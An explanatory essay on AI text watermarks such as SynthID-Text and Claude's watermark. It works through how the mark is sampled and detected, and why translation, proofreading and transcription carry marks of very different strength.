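# Should AI text watermarks apply to translation, proofreading and transcription?

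## Text watermarks and tasks that transform a user's content

A text watermark is a pattern in a language model's word choices that readers cannot see but anyone with the secret key can test for. Google has put one into text from its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act. People can use the watermark to check whether a model helped produce a text, but many of the tasks they give these models start from text they already have.

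When someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the argument, the examples and their order are still the writer's. The translation nevertheless carries the mark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "because in this case every word is chosen by Claude". If a teacher later has the English essay tested, the detector will probably report a mark, and although that report will be correct, the teacher may learn very little from it. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, says a watermark may reveal only that the writer needed help with English. The same problem arises in offices. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press release that people drafted and Claude only tidied, translated or formatted.

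Should the mark be in that essay at all? If so, should it also be in an essay whose commas Claude corrected, or in the transcript of a recorded lecture? The answer depends partly on how a mark gets into text, because some of these tasks leave far more room for it than others.

### How a mark gets into text and how a detector finds it

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software called the sampler picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The sampler adds that token to the text and the process repeats. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, but "overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance, and which of them appears depends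 on the sampler's random choice.

With a watermark, the sampler computes its random number from a secret key, which the company keeps, and the few words that come just before, instead of using an ordinary random number. Different preceding words give a different number, so the sampler may choose "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, and there is no list of favoured words for a reader to notice. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. The players would not see a difference, but someone who knew pi and had a record of the moves could work out afterwards where they came from. Claude's sampler uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

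The detector is a program that uses the key to work out which words the key favoured at each position in a text, then measures how often the actual words match. Text written without the model matches about as often as chance predicts, while text from the marked model matches more often. A single match is not evidence of a watermark, but a long passage may contain hundreds of positions to check. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* compares this to a series of coin tosses that all come up heads, where the most likely explanation is a loaded coin. Real watermarks produce a much less lopsided result, so a detector needs a fair amount of text.

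A watermark also needs text in which the model had some freedom of choice. Researchers call this freedom entropy, meaning how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next words. When a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark key can't influence the choice. When proofreading, the model reproduces the user's text word by word, but that text already determines nearly every word, so only the corrections can carry the watermark. Translation leaves the model more choice, because a Polish sentence determines what its English translation must convey but allows many ways to word it.

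Translation can remove a mark as well as add one. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says that the detector's confidence can fall greatly when someone translates marked text into another language, because translation replaces the marked words. The Polish essay, by contrast, had no mark until the marking model translated it.

A positive result can mislead in two ways. A statistical false positive occurs when the detector flags text that the marked model never touched, because the writer's words happened to agree with the key. A provider can make this rarer by requiring stronger agreement. False attribution occurs when the detector is correct, but the person reading the result takes the mark as proof that the model authored content it only transformed. The Polish essay is at risk of false attribution, and a more accurate detector would not prevent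 it. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post from the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, explains that the mark encodes only that the sampler behind the words held Anthropic's key. It does not include the user's name or request.

### Hidden characters, file metadata and style detectors

Anthropic announced its watermark some days before it explained the method, so people guessed how it worked. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, first guessed that the company would insert invisible characters into the text. He retracts that guess in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Dathathri and colleagues class marks of that kind as edit-based watermarks, because software adds them to finished text. A simple search-and-replace can remove them. A pattern in the words survives copying and pasting, would survive retyping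 by hand, and fades only as the words change.

Signed file metadata is different from a text watermark. Content Credentials, for example, are signed records attached to a file of how it was made or edited. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Anthropic attaches them to images and some other files that Claude produces. The record is stored beside the content, so taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it.

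Each of these methods works equally well on any output. A company could attach a metadata record to a file containing a verbatim transcript as easily as to one containing a poem. A text watermark, however, requires the model to have some choice of words, so the task determines how strong the watermark can be.

Style detectors such as Pangram need no key and no help from the company that made the model. They look for habits of phrasing, such as the frequent use of "quietly" that Anthropic mentions as typical of AI prose, so they can misclassify people who naturally write that way. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors frequently classed essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. A Polish writer who wrote her essay in English herself might fail a style detector but would almost certainly pass a watermark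 test. If Claude translated her essay from Polish, the watermark test would probably flag it, however much of the thinking was hers.

### From transcription to generation

A generation task asks the model to supply the substance of the content, such as an essay on the causes of the First World War from a one-line prompt. A transformation task asks it to change the form of supplied content while keeping the meaning. The practical difference is that a transformation can be checked against an original, which the First World War essay doesn't have. For example, someone who reads both languages can compare the Polish and English versions of a translated essay and find the model's mistakes.

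Most requests fall between pure copying and pure invention. The table orders tasks by how much the model contributes, from least to most.

| Task | Who chooses the words | Who supplies the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The speaker or original writer | The speaker or original writer |
| Reformatting | The original writer | The original writer |
| Proofreading | The original writer, apart from corrections | The original writer |
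| Translation | The model | The original writer |
| Paraphrasing | The model, for the most part | The original writer, with shifts of emphasis |
| Summarising | The model, for the most part | The original writer, but the model decides what to keep |
| Expanding notes | The model, for the most part | The user for the main points, the model for the rest |
| Generation | The model | The model |

The boundaries between these tasks are not sharp. A transcript that leaves out false starts and repetitions is already lightly edited. Proofreading becomes rewriting when a user asks the model to "tighten this up", and such a request leaves what Blopig calls a partial signal, which is hard to interpret. Every sentence in a summary of the Polish essay might be faithful to it, but if the model dropped the writer's main reservation, the summary would make a bolder claim than the essay did. Expanding notes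 requires the model to add even more, since it can turn five bullet points into a two-page letter only by supplying the reasons that connect them. The name of the task is therefore only a rough guide, and comparing the input with the output is a safer test.

European regulators make a similar distinction. The AI Act exempts assistive "standard editing" from the duty to mark, and the European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that an edit loses this exemption when it materially changes the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. The Commission lists grammar correction, formatting, transcripts of conversations and translation as exempt, even though translation replaces every word. Summaries need a mark, and so does paraphrasing that goes beyond minor stylistic correction.

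### Who chose the words, and whose meaning they carry

Two competing criteria for watermarking a text are whether the model chose the words (the wording criterion) and whether it supplied their meaning (the meaning criterion).

The sociologist Erving Goffman drew this distinction before language models existed, because he thought the word "speaker" was too crude. *Footing* (Gill, 2023) summarizes his terms. The "animator" utters the words, the "author" selects them, and the "principal" is the person whose ideas or beliefs they express. When a minister reads out a speechwriter's text, the minister is the animator and the principal, and the speechwriter is the author. In the case of the translated essay, the model is the author in Goffman's narrow sense, and the Polish writer is the principal. Everyday English uses "author" for both roles, which makes it easy to attribute a text falsely.

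Neither criterion requires a mark on proofread text, because both the words and the meaning are the user's, while both criteria require one on purely generated text. They conflict on translation, because the model supplies the wording and the writer supplies the meaning. The law firm Covington reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treated AI translations as substantive changes that require marking, and that the final version of July 2026 moved them to the exempt list.

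The better criterion depends on what the person testing the text wants to know. Suppose the Polish essay is about the partition of Poland, and two teachers receive the English version. The watermark is the right evidence for the English teacher, who is grading the student's command of English, but it doesn't show the history teacher, who is grading the argument, whose argument it is. Earp and three co-authors address the history teacher's kind of question when they argue that even perfect detection may correlate poorly with how much a human contributed intellectually. English Wikipedia's rules for editors are close to the meaning criterion. Quartz reports that a March 2026 policy bars editors from generating articles with language models, but lets them use AI for basic copyediting of their own writing if the tool adds no new content, and for help with translation if they know the source language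 well enough. A watermark that follows wording would flag both a permitted translation and a forbidden article.

The meaning criterion has its own weakness, because wording and meaning cannot be fully separated. Gruber insists that "no two synonyms carry the exact same meaning", and compares "He leaped at the chance" with "He jumped at the opportunity". He is arguing against watermarks in general, but his point also applies to the idea that a translation carries only its original writer's meaning. When a model chooses between two English words, it may specify a shade of meaning that the Polish left open. That difference can matter a great deal in a contract or a poem. It probably matters little in most essays, where the English version still makes the same argument as the Polish.

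The wording criterion is also much easier to apply. Watermarking roughly matches it automatically, because the pattern is concentrated where the model had a choice of words and nearly absent where it copied. Applying the meaning criterion requires a person or program to look at the request, or compare the result with the original, and decide whether the criterion is met.

### Possible policies

A company that builds a watermark into its models has five broad options for transformation tasks.

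- It can mark everything, as Anthropic does by marking at the level of the model, so that, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark is present whichever Claude product the text comes from.
- It can exempt by task, with software that recognises a request to proofread or translate and switches the mark off for that answer.
- It can exempt by product, so that a dedicated translation or transcription tool produces unmarked text while the company's general chatbot goes on marking.
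- It can let the user choose, through a setting that turns the mark on or off.
- It can use a separate mark for transformed text, for instance with a second key, so that a detector could report that the model had reworked existing content.

Marking everything applies the wording criterion without exceptions. James Padolsey, a software developer quoted on Daring Fireball, objects that this "discards distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". A task exemption can keep those distinctions, and a research prototype already works this way. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026), a small model reads each prompt and applies whichever of the provider's written rules fits it. The system marks the answer to a question about a persistent cough, but not the answer to a request to make a medical disclaimer more readable. An exemption by product avoids the need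 to read prompts, but it treats the same translation differently in two of the same company's products. A user setting also avoids that need, but it gives the decision to the person who may have most to gain from unmarked text. A separate mark for transformations would keep both facts about the Polish essay, just as the title page of a translated novel names the novelist and the translator. The company would still have to tell a transformation from a generation before it knew which key to use.

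## How the watermark works and why the task sets its strength

Claude's watermark uses a method called SynthID-Text. Its strength in a translation or a proofread essay depends on how freely the model can choose its words, so nobody at Anthropic or Google has to set it. In the simplest version of the method, a detector may need 400 times as much text to detect the watermark in light proofreading as in open prose.

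### One word, step by step

The software begins with a seed, which is a number that determines everything random-looking that happens next. It computes the seed from the secret key and the last few tokens of the text. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced a public version of the method, recommends working with runs of five tokens, meaning the candidate for the next position and the four tokens before it. (For simplicity, the rest of this section treats a token as a word.)

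The software uses the seed to give every candidate word a row of scores, each 0 or 1. The scores are pseudorandom, meaning that they look like coin tosses but the same seed always reproduces them. Each word gets one score for every round of the tournament that follows. Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 rounds, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses three in his example in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. He returns to the sentence "The weather today is cold and", with four candidates for the next word.

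| Candidate | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler now draws eight entrants using the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. In Raschka's example, "grey" enters four times, "overcast" twice, and "cloudy" and "gloomy" once each. The entrants compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The word with the higher score for that round advances, and a random choice settles ties. In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast", "cloudy" wins a tie with "grey", "overcast" wins a tie with "gloomy", and "grey" is paired with another "grey". In the second round, "grey" wins a tie with "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" then beats "overcast" in the final and becomes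 the next word in the model's sentence.

A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion entrants for every word, so practical software calculates the effect of each round without drawing the entrants. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. If q is the combined probability of all the words that score 1 in a round, the round multiplies the probability of each of those words by 2 − q and that of every other word by 1 − q. With the scores in the table, three rounds raise the probability of "grey" from 50% to about 82%.

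The advantage of "grey" lasts for only one position. Each score is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the multiplier for any word averages exactly 1 over all possible seeds, and "grey" still comes up half the time in the long run. This holds only if each position gets fresh scores. A run of words that occurs twice in an answer produces the same seed twice, so Feng and colleagues' software skips the mark at the repeat.

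To test a text, the detector computes the seed at each position and looks up the scores of the word there. In Raschka's example, "grey" contributes two 1s out of a possible three, while "overcast" would contribute one. A surplus of 1s across the whole text indicates the mark. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt, so if a request for a translation and a request for an original essay produced the same English text, it would give both the same score.

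### Two earlier schemes

In 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised what he believes was the first watermark for language models. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a keyed function scores every short run of tokens, and the sampler uses those scores in place of ordinary randomness. Where several tokens are equally probable, the sampler picks the one with the highest score. The detector adds up the scores and checks whether the total is unusually high. Aaronson could prove an upper limit on how much text the detector needs, and that limit depends on the average entropy of the model's choices. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he describes SynthID as a descendant of this scheme and says the main technical problem it solved was detection without the prompt.

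*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method, which uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The detector counts green tokens. In the strictest version, the model may never use a red token, so it can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red. A softer version only raises the probability of green tokens. This has a large effect when many words are about equally good and almost none when one word is nearly certain, so the strength of this watermark also depends on the task. Unlike a SynthID-Text tournament, however, the boost doesn't average out over seeds, so it changes the model's overall probabilities.

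### The expected score of one word

The link between freedom of choice and the strength of the mark is easiest to calculate for a tournament with one round and two entrants. The sampler draws two words independently from the model's probabilities, and the word with the higher score wins. The detector later reads the winner's score, so the strength of the mark depends on how often that score is 1.

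The watermark's strength depends on whether the two entrants are the same word. Let C be the probability that they are. The chance of drawing "grey" twice is 0.50 × 0.50, and the chance of drawing "overcast" twice is 0.30 × 0.30. C is the sum of these squared probabilities over all the words.

If the entrants are the same word, the tournament has nothing to decide. That word wins with whatever score it has, which is 1 half the time. If they are different words, each has its own coin-toss score, and the winner scores 0 only when both words do. This happens a quarter of the time, so the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

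expected score = C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1/4)(1 − C).

*More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula as 3/4 − C/4, which equals 1/2 + (1/4)(1 − C). Any text scores 1/2 by chance, so the watermark adds only the second term, (1/4)(1 − C). Here 1 − C is the chance that two draws from the model would produce different words, which gives an exact definition of the model's freedom of choice. Feng and colleagues call C the collision probability, and its negative logarithm is a standard measure of entropy.

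For the four weather words, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365, so the expected score is about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 after "Principia" and one other word has the remaining 0.01, C is about 0.98 and the expected score is 0.505. If "Mathematica" were certain, C would be 1, the expected score would be exactly 0.5, and the word would carry no watermark. With a huge number of equally likely words, the expected score approaches its upper limit of 0.75.

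The tournament has little effect where the model has almost no choice of next token, so the watermark needs no separate step to switch it off there. Anthropic says that the watermark isn't applied to the token after "2 + 2 =". The tournament alone would have that result, even without a filter that detects sums, because both candidate tokens would almost always be "4".

### How much text each task needs

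One position gives only weak evidence, so the detector adds up the scores from many positions. For T unmarked words, the number of 1s behaves like the number of heads in T tosses of a fair coin. It averages T/2, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance deviation) of (√T)/2. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds T/2. A detector that flags only texts with z above 2.33 will wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

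In marked text, each word adds an average surplus of (1/4)(1 − C), so the surplus over T words is T/4 times the average of (1 − C). Dividing by √T/2 gives

expected z = 0.5 × √T × average of (1 − C).

Because the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, a task that leaves half as much freedom needs four times as much text to reach the same z-score, and one that leaves a tenth as much needs a hundred times as much. The next table applies the formula to three tasks. The averages in its second column are illustrative, not measured.

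| Task | Average of (1 − C) | Expected share of 1s | Expected z for 500 words | Words needed for an expected z of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prose | 0.5 | 62.5% | 5.6 | about 87 |
| Translation | 0.2 | 55% | 2.2 | about 543 |
| Light proofreading | 0.025 | 50.6% | 0.28 | about 34,700 |

On these assumptions, a paragraph of open prose is enough to detect the watermark, while a translated essay needs to be about two pages long. A lightly proofread text would need to be roughly half a novel long, and a proofread 500-word essay would score barely above chance.

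At these lengths, the detector would catch only about half of marked texts, because their expected score only just reaches the threshold. To catch 95% at the same threshold, it would need roughly 250 words of open prose, 1,600 words of translation or 100,000 words of lightly proofread text.

The value for translation reflects a mix of fixed and free words. In an essay on the partition of Poland, the names, dates and quoted figures allow hardly any variation in English. The remaining freedom is mostly in verbs, connectives and word order. The translator model could write that the partitions "brought the Polish state to an end" or that they "put an end to the Polish state", and once it has written "brought", several of the following words are nearly settled. The value would probably be below 0.2 for a literal translation of a contract and above 0.2 for a loose translation of a poem.

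The figure of 0.025 for proofreading comes from assuming that the model has as much freedom as in open prose at one word in 20 and none at the other 19. The free positions include some where the model changes nothing. If a comma is optional, the model may give a probability of 0.6 to leaving it out and 0.4 to putting it in, and the key can then influence which version the user gets back. "Tighten this up" creates many more free positions than "fix the typos", so the strength of the watermark can differ greatly between two requests that a user would call proofreading.

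Even people who know the method well find it hard to estimate this freedom from the name of a task. Anthropic expects code to carry a weaker mark than other text because so much of it has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose the variable names and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both could be right about different programs. Re-indenting existing code leaves a model almost none of the choices Aaronson lists.

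The watermark's strength also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler prefers the likeliest words. Halving the temperature squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1, which takes "grey" from 50% to about 68%. The value of 1 − C for the weather sentence drops from 0.635 to about 0.47, and the amount of text needed nearly doubles. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes its top word, so the key can't influence the choice. Aaronson's scheme has the same limit. *Theory and AI Alignment* describes it as working for any model that runs at a nonzero temperature. A translation service that uses a low temperature for consistency would therefore leave a fainter mark than a chatbot given the same Polish essay.

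### What changes with thirty rounds

Real systems run many rounds, so their detectors collect many scores per word and generally need much less text than the table gives. But 30 rounds don't provide 30 times the evidence, because each round moves probability towards the words that scored well, which on average leaves less choice for the next round. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected share of 1s cannot rise from one round to the next. When they tested SynthID-Text, going from 20 rounds to 30 made almost no difference to detection with one of their two models. They got better results by weakening every round slightly, which left more choice for later ones. Because later rounds usually have less choice, the detector in *TextSeal* (2026) gives them less weight than early ones.

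Extra rounds cannot watermark a copied word, because when one word has all the probability, every match in every round is that word against itself. The word counts in the table apply to the one-round version, and only the comparison between tasks holds for a real system. Open prose will still need the least text to detect the watermark, and light proofreading by far the most.

### Copied words dilute the signal

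Copied words also weaken the evidence from the words the model chose. Each copied word's score is effectively a coin toss, so it adds chance variation without adding to the expected surplus of 1s. This makes the surplus harder for the detector to distinguish from chance.

Suppose Claude writes 87 words of open prose with an expected surplus of about eleven 1s. The standard deviation for 87 words is about 4.7, so the expected z-score is 2.33. The user then pastes the passage into their own report, bringing the total to 1,000 words. The expected surplus is still about 11, but the standard deviation rises to 15.8 and the expected z-score falls to 0.69. Claude's words and their scores are unchanged, but a test of the whole report would probably miss them.

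Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an extreme case of copying when they examined the texts their detector had missed. A watermarked model had generated every token, but typically it had memorised a piece of human writing and was reproducing it exactly or nearly so.

One remedy is to test a document a passage at a time. Aaronson thinks a detector could in principle identify which parts of a long text came from the model, and this should work for the 87 words in the report, which are all in one place. It wouldn't help much with proofreading, where the corrections are scattered and every passage is mostly the user's words. Testing more passages also raises the chance of a false positive, so each passage would need a stricter threshold.

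A detector could instead ignore the copied words and count only those the model was free to choose. To identify them, it would have to run the model again on the original request. Raschka points out that this would take a lot of computation, and that the person checking often doesn't know the prompt. A teacher with a finished essay, for example, has neither the prompt nor the student's draft.

### When the draft already carries a mark

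Copying dilutes the watermark when the user wrote the draft being proofread, but preserves it when Claude wrote the draft in an earlier conversation. A word's scores depend on the key, the word itself and the few words before it. These all stay the same when a model copies a passage exactly, so each word keeps the scores it had in the draft. The proofreading adds almost nothing to the mark, but the user still gets back marked text.

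Corrections weaken the watermark somewhat. If the software works with runs of five words, changing one word alters its own scores and the seeds for the next four, but later words keep their original scores. In the one-round calculation, a 500-word draft by Claude starts with an expected z-score of 5.6. Twenty-five scattered corrections, or one word in 20, disturb at most 125 positions, and the other 375 words keep the expected score at about 4.2. If the user had written the 500-word essay and Claude had corrected 25 words, the expected score would be 0.28.

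How well an old mark survives depends partly on how many preceding words the provider uses for the seed. According to Hugging Face, using more words makes the mark easier to detect but more fragile when someone edits the text. Feng and colleagues make use of this fragility by combining an ordinary mark with a second one whose seed depends on all the text so far, so that a single change disrupts the second mark from that point on. If the first mark is present and the second is broken, someone has probably altered the text since the model produced it. Such a system could detect that someone had corrected a Claude draft. It would not help with the translated Polish essay, which might reach the teacher exactly as the model wrote it and so count as intact.

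Quotation works the same way as copying. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that quoted Claude text could carry the watermark into another document. By the same reasoning, if a minister reads out a speech that Claude wrote, an accurate transcript could test positive even if a human stenographer typed it. Differences in punctuation would change some of the seeds, but most runs of words would match the script.

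This limits what a task exemption can do. A provider could switch off the mark whenever a user asks for proofreading, but the result would still test positive if the draft came from the provider's own marked model. Removing the old mark would require rewording the text, which someone who asks for light proofreading doesn't want.

If Claude translated the Polish essay into English, by contrast, the English version would carry a new watermark of about the same strength whether a student or Claude had written the Polish. A clear positive result is therefore no evidence of who wrote the original when a teacher knows that Claude translated it. If the teacher knows instead that Claude's proofreading changed only the commas, the result is good evidence that Claude had also worded much of the draft.

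## What experiments show, task by task

Experiments broadly support the ordering the formula predicts. Researchers have detected watermarks in machine-translated documents, but those in computer code, which must be exact to work, are almost undetectable. However, most of these experiments used older models or watermarks other than SynthID-Text, and outsiders cannot repeat them on Claude or Gemini. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, therefore distinguish evidence about a family of watermarks, which anyone can test on a public model, from evidence about a deployed system, whose settings only the company knows. Nearly all measurements of transformation tasks are evidence of the first kind.

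### Translation

Google researchers watermarked machine translations to stop the company's translation system from learning from its own output (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011, *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*). They collected translated texts from the web to train the system, and found that translation plug-ins on websites had produced about half of the Tagalog–English material.

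For each English sentence, their system listed 100 candidate translations. A secret function turned each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, and the system favored candidates with many 1s unless they were much worse than its first choice. The detector counted the 1s in a whole document. The team tested translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Turkish, with documents averaging about 350 words for French and 100 for Turkish. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked documents and accepted a loss of 0.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. With these settings, the detector caught 85% of the marked French text and over 90% in the other three languages. A second version scored runs of three to five words instead of whole sentences, so that the mark would survive small edits, and caught 77% of the marked French text.

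Most of those documents were shorter than the 543 words that the one-round formula gave for translation. Shorter texts were enough partly because the detector was set to allow five times as many false alarms. The system could also choose among 100 whole sentences and was designed to favour high-scoring ones, whereas a SynthID-Text tournament can leave the model's average probabilities unchanged. A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for filtering training data, where a mistake removes one web page, but a teacher testing 200 unwatermarked essays would wrongly flag about ten.

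The 2011 system assembled sentences from phrases it had learned, so its exact figures are a poor guide to how a modern language model would perform. Its finding that a page of translation offers enough choice to carry a mark probably still holds. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) tests its own watermark on German–English translations by Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, two open models that reason before they answer. The watermark favours words that fit the model's reasoning, and it reached an AUC of about 87 with both models. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. An AUC of 87 would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. If the marked and unmarked scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 23% of the marked translations.

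Professional translation is harder still. Savenkov writes in *What AI Watermarking Means for Automatic Translation* that translation software typically handles segments of 20 to 60 tokens, with a glossary that fixes the terminology and a temperature close to zero. He runs a translation company that sells a way to record which model did what, so he has an interest in concluding that detectors fail. But *TTMark* (2026) supports the technical point, reporting that low temperatures and rules that discard unlikely words, both common in deployed systems, make marks significantly harder to detect. It proposes marking pairs of tokens instead of single ones. The usual detection statistics suit longer texts, so *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) treats each translated sentence as one yes-or-no test.

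### Summaries and text written from data

Summaries reuse many of their source's words. *Watermarking Conditional Text Generation for AI Detection* (Fu, Xiong and Dong, 2023) cites an analysis of news summaries in which over 80% of the tokens also appeared in the article. The share was above 60% even in a collection known for freer wording. A watermark that pushes the model away from those words can damage the summary.

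Fu and colleagues measured the damage by adding the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues to BART and Flan-T5, two families of small language models. The models summarised news articles and turned database entries into sentences. One entry listed Mandy Patinkin as Pool Man in the 1978 film *The Big Fix*. The watermarked model generated a nonexistent episode called "The Big Polliners" because important names were on the red list.

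The strict version of the watermark, which bans red words entirely, reduced Flan-T5's BLEU score on one set of database entries from 59.8 to 1.8. The softer version reduced it to 45.4 and had less effect on news summaries. With the softer version, BART's single-word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 43.8 to 42.5 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

Fu and colleagues then put words from the source, and words close to them in meaning, on the green list. Quality largely recovered and the marked texts had higher z-scores. But people also use an article's words when they summarise it, so unmarked human summaries scored higher too, and the detector became worse at distinguishing them from marked texts, which the researchers call a "detection paradox". They report average z-scores and AUC, not how many texts a detector would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, so their results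 can't be compared directly with those for translation.

The non-distorting version of SynthID-Text avoids the loss of quality because it never bans a name that the model predicts with near certainty. But the overlap between summaries and their sources comes from the task itself, so it will affect newer models too. The same applies to routine business text. Savenkov gives the example "Invoice #4187 is due March 3", which a professional translator and a machine would translate identically, so no detector could tell the two translations apart.

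### Rephrasing, proofreading and transcription

The experiments closest to proofreading come from researchers at Meta. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) told models to rephrase existing text while "strictly preserving its original meaning, style, and structure". The models added a watermark as they wrote. Aaronson's scheme gave the best balance of quality and detectability under ordinary sampling, and SynthID-Text was among the next best.

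In one example, a small Llama model rewrote a passage of about 200 tokens from *A Christmas Carol*. Unmarked text would score as high as the rewrite only about once in 60,000 tests. But the model changed nearly every sentence, which would be unacceptable in proofreading. It even replaced Scrooge's pun that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost with "more of gristle than of flesh".

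Larger models preserved the meaning better, and they left weaker marks because they were more certain of their wording. Google's Gemma 3 models, even the smallest, almost never produced a strong mark. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which rephrased Wikipedia passages in four languages. Its outputs were 400 to 600 tokens long and marked with Aaronson's scheme. Each entry is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high as the median rephrased passage.

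| Language | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 in 68 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Spanish | 1 in 41 | 1 in 26,000 |
| French | 1 in 6 | 1 in 640 |
| Russian | 1 in 23 | 1 in 95,000 |

At the lower temperature, the median passage falls short of the 1-in-100 threshold in every language, even though the model was free to reword whole sentences. At a temperature of 1.0, it meets the threshold in all four languages, but the rewrites stray slightly further from the original meaning. Proofreading allows much less freedom than rephrasing, so its marks should be weaker at either temperature. Current frontier models would probably leave weaker marks than Llama-3.1-8B at the same settings, if marks continue to weaken as models get larger.

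A request to rephrase doesn't guarantee that the model will only rephrase. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens in one go, the results were 30% shorter on average because the model had started to summarise. A provider that went by the user's request alone would have misclassified these outputs.

Fernandez and colleagues also tried a practical way to ignore copied words. Their detector ran a language model on the finished text, without the original, and skipped words that the model could easily predict. This helped in some configurations, but never by more than 20%. A teacher who has only the finished essay would therefore gain little from this method.

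Detection mostly failed on code, where the output has to be correct. The same researchers had models rephrase short Python functions, mostly under 200 tokens, and set the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000. The detector caught none of the functions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote, at any temperature they tried. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it caught 4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 41% at 1.4, but at the higher setting only 71% of the functions still worked. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text itself on newly generated code from two open models, and detection was again close to chance. These results support Anthropic's expectation that code carries a weak mark more than Aaronson's view that most code has plenty of entropy, but a long program would give a detector more to count than a short function does.

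None of these experiments covers light proofreading. Anthropic says the watermark has little to act on when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, but that is an explanation of the mechanism, not a measurement. Nemecek and colleagues point out that without access to the detector, nobody outside the company can measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has lightly edited.

The experiments do not cover transcription either, so the watermark's strength there can only be estimated from theory. An hour's lecture contains about 9,000 words. Suppose the model can choose as freely as in open prose at one word in 100, perhaps where it must decide on punctuation or an unclear word. The one-round formula then gives an expected z-score of 0.24, far below the threshold of 2.33. Even a long, faithful transcript would probably look unmarked, unless the speaker was reading marked text aloud.

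### Quality when only one word is right

Google has tested with real users whether watermarking affects quality. According to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, it sent prompts at random to either the ordinary Gemini or a watermarked version. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. They found no difference in users' preferences.

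The trial covered so many responses that a large general loss of quality is unlikely. But Google ran the trial itself and reported only aggregate results, as Nemecek and colleagues note, so a problem confined to translation might not show up among millions of other responses. User ratings are also a poor test of translation, because someone who needs a Polish essay put into English may not know enough English to notice a wrong term.

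Suppose the essay mentions the *rozbiory*, which historians writing in English call the partitions of Poland. The model gives "partitions" a probability of 95% and the wrong term, "divisions", 5%. In a one-round tournament, the chance of "divisions" rises to 9.75% if only "divisions" scores 1, and falls to 0.25% if only "partitions" does. If the scores are equal, it stays at 5%. These cases average out to 5%, so the wrong term is no more common overall with the watermark than with ordinary sampling.

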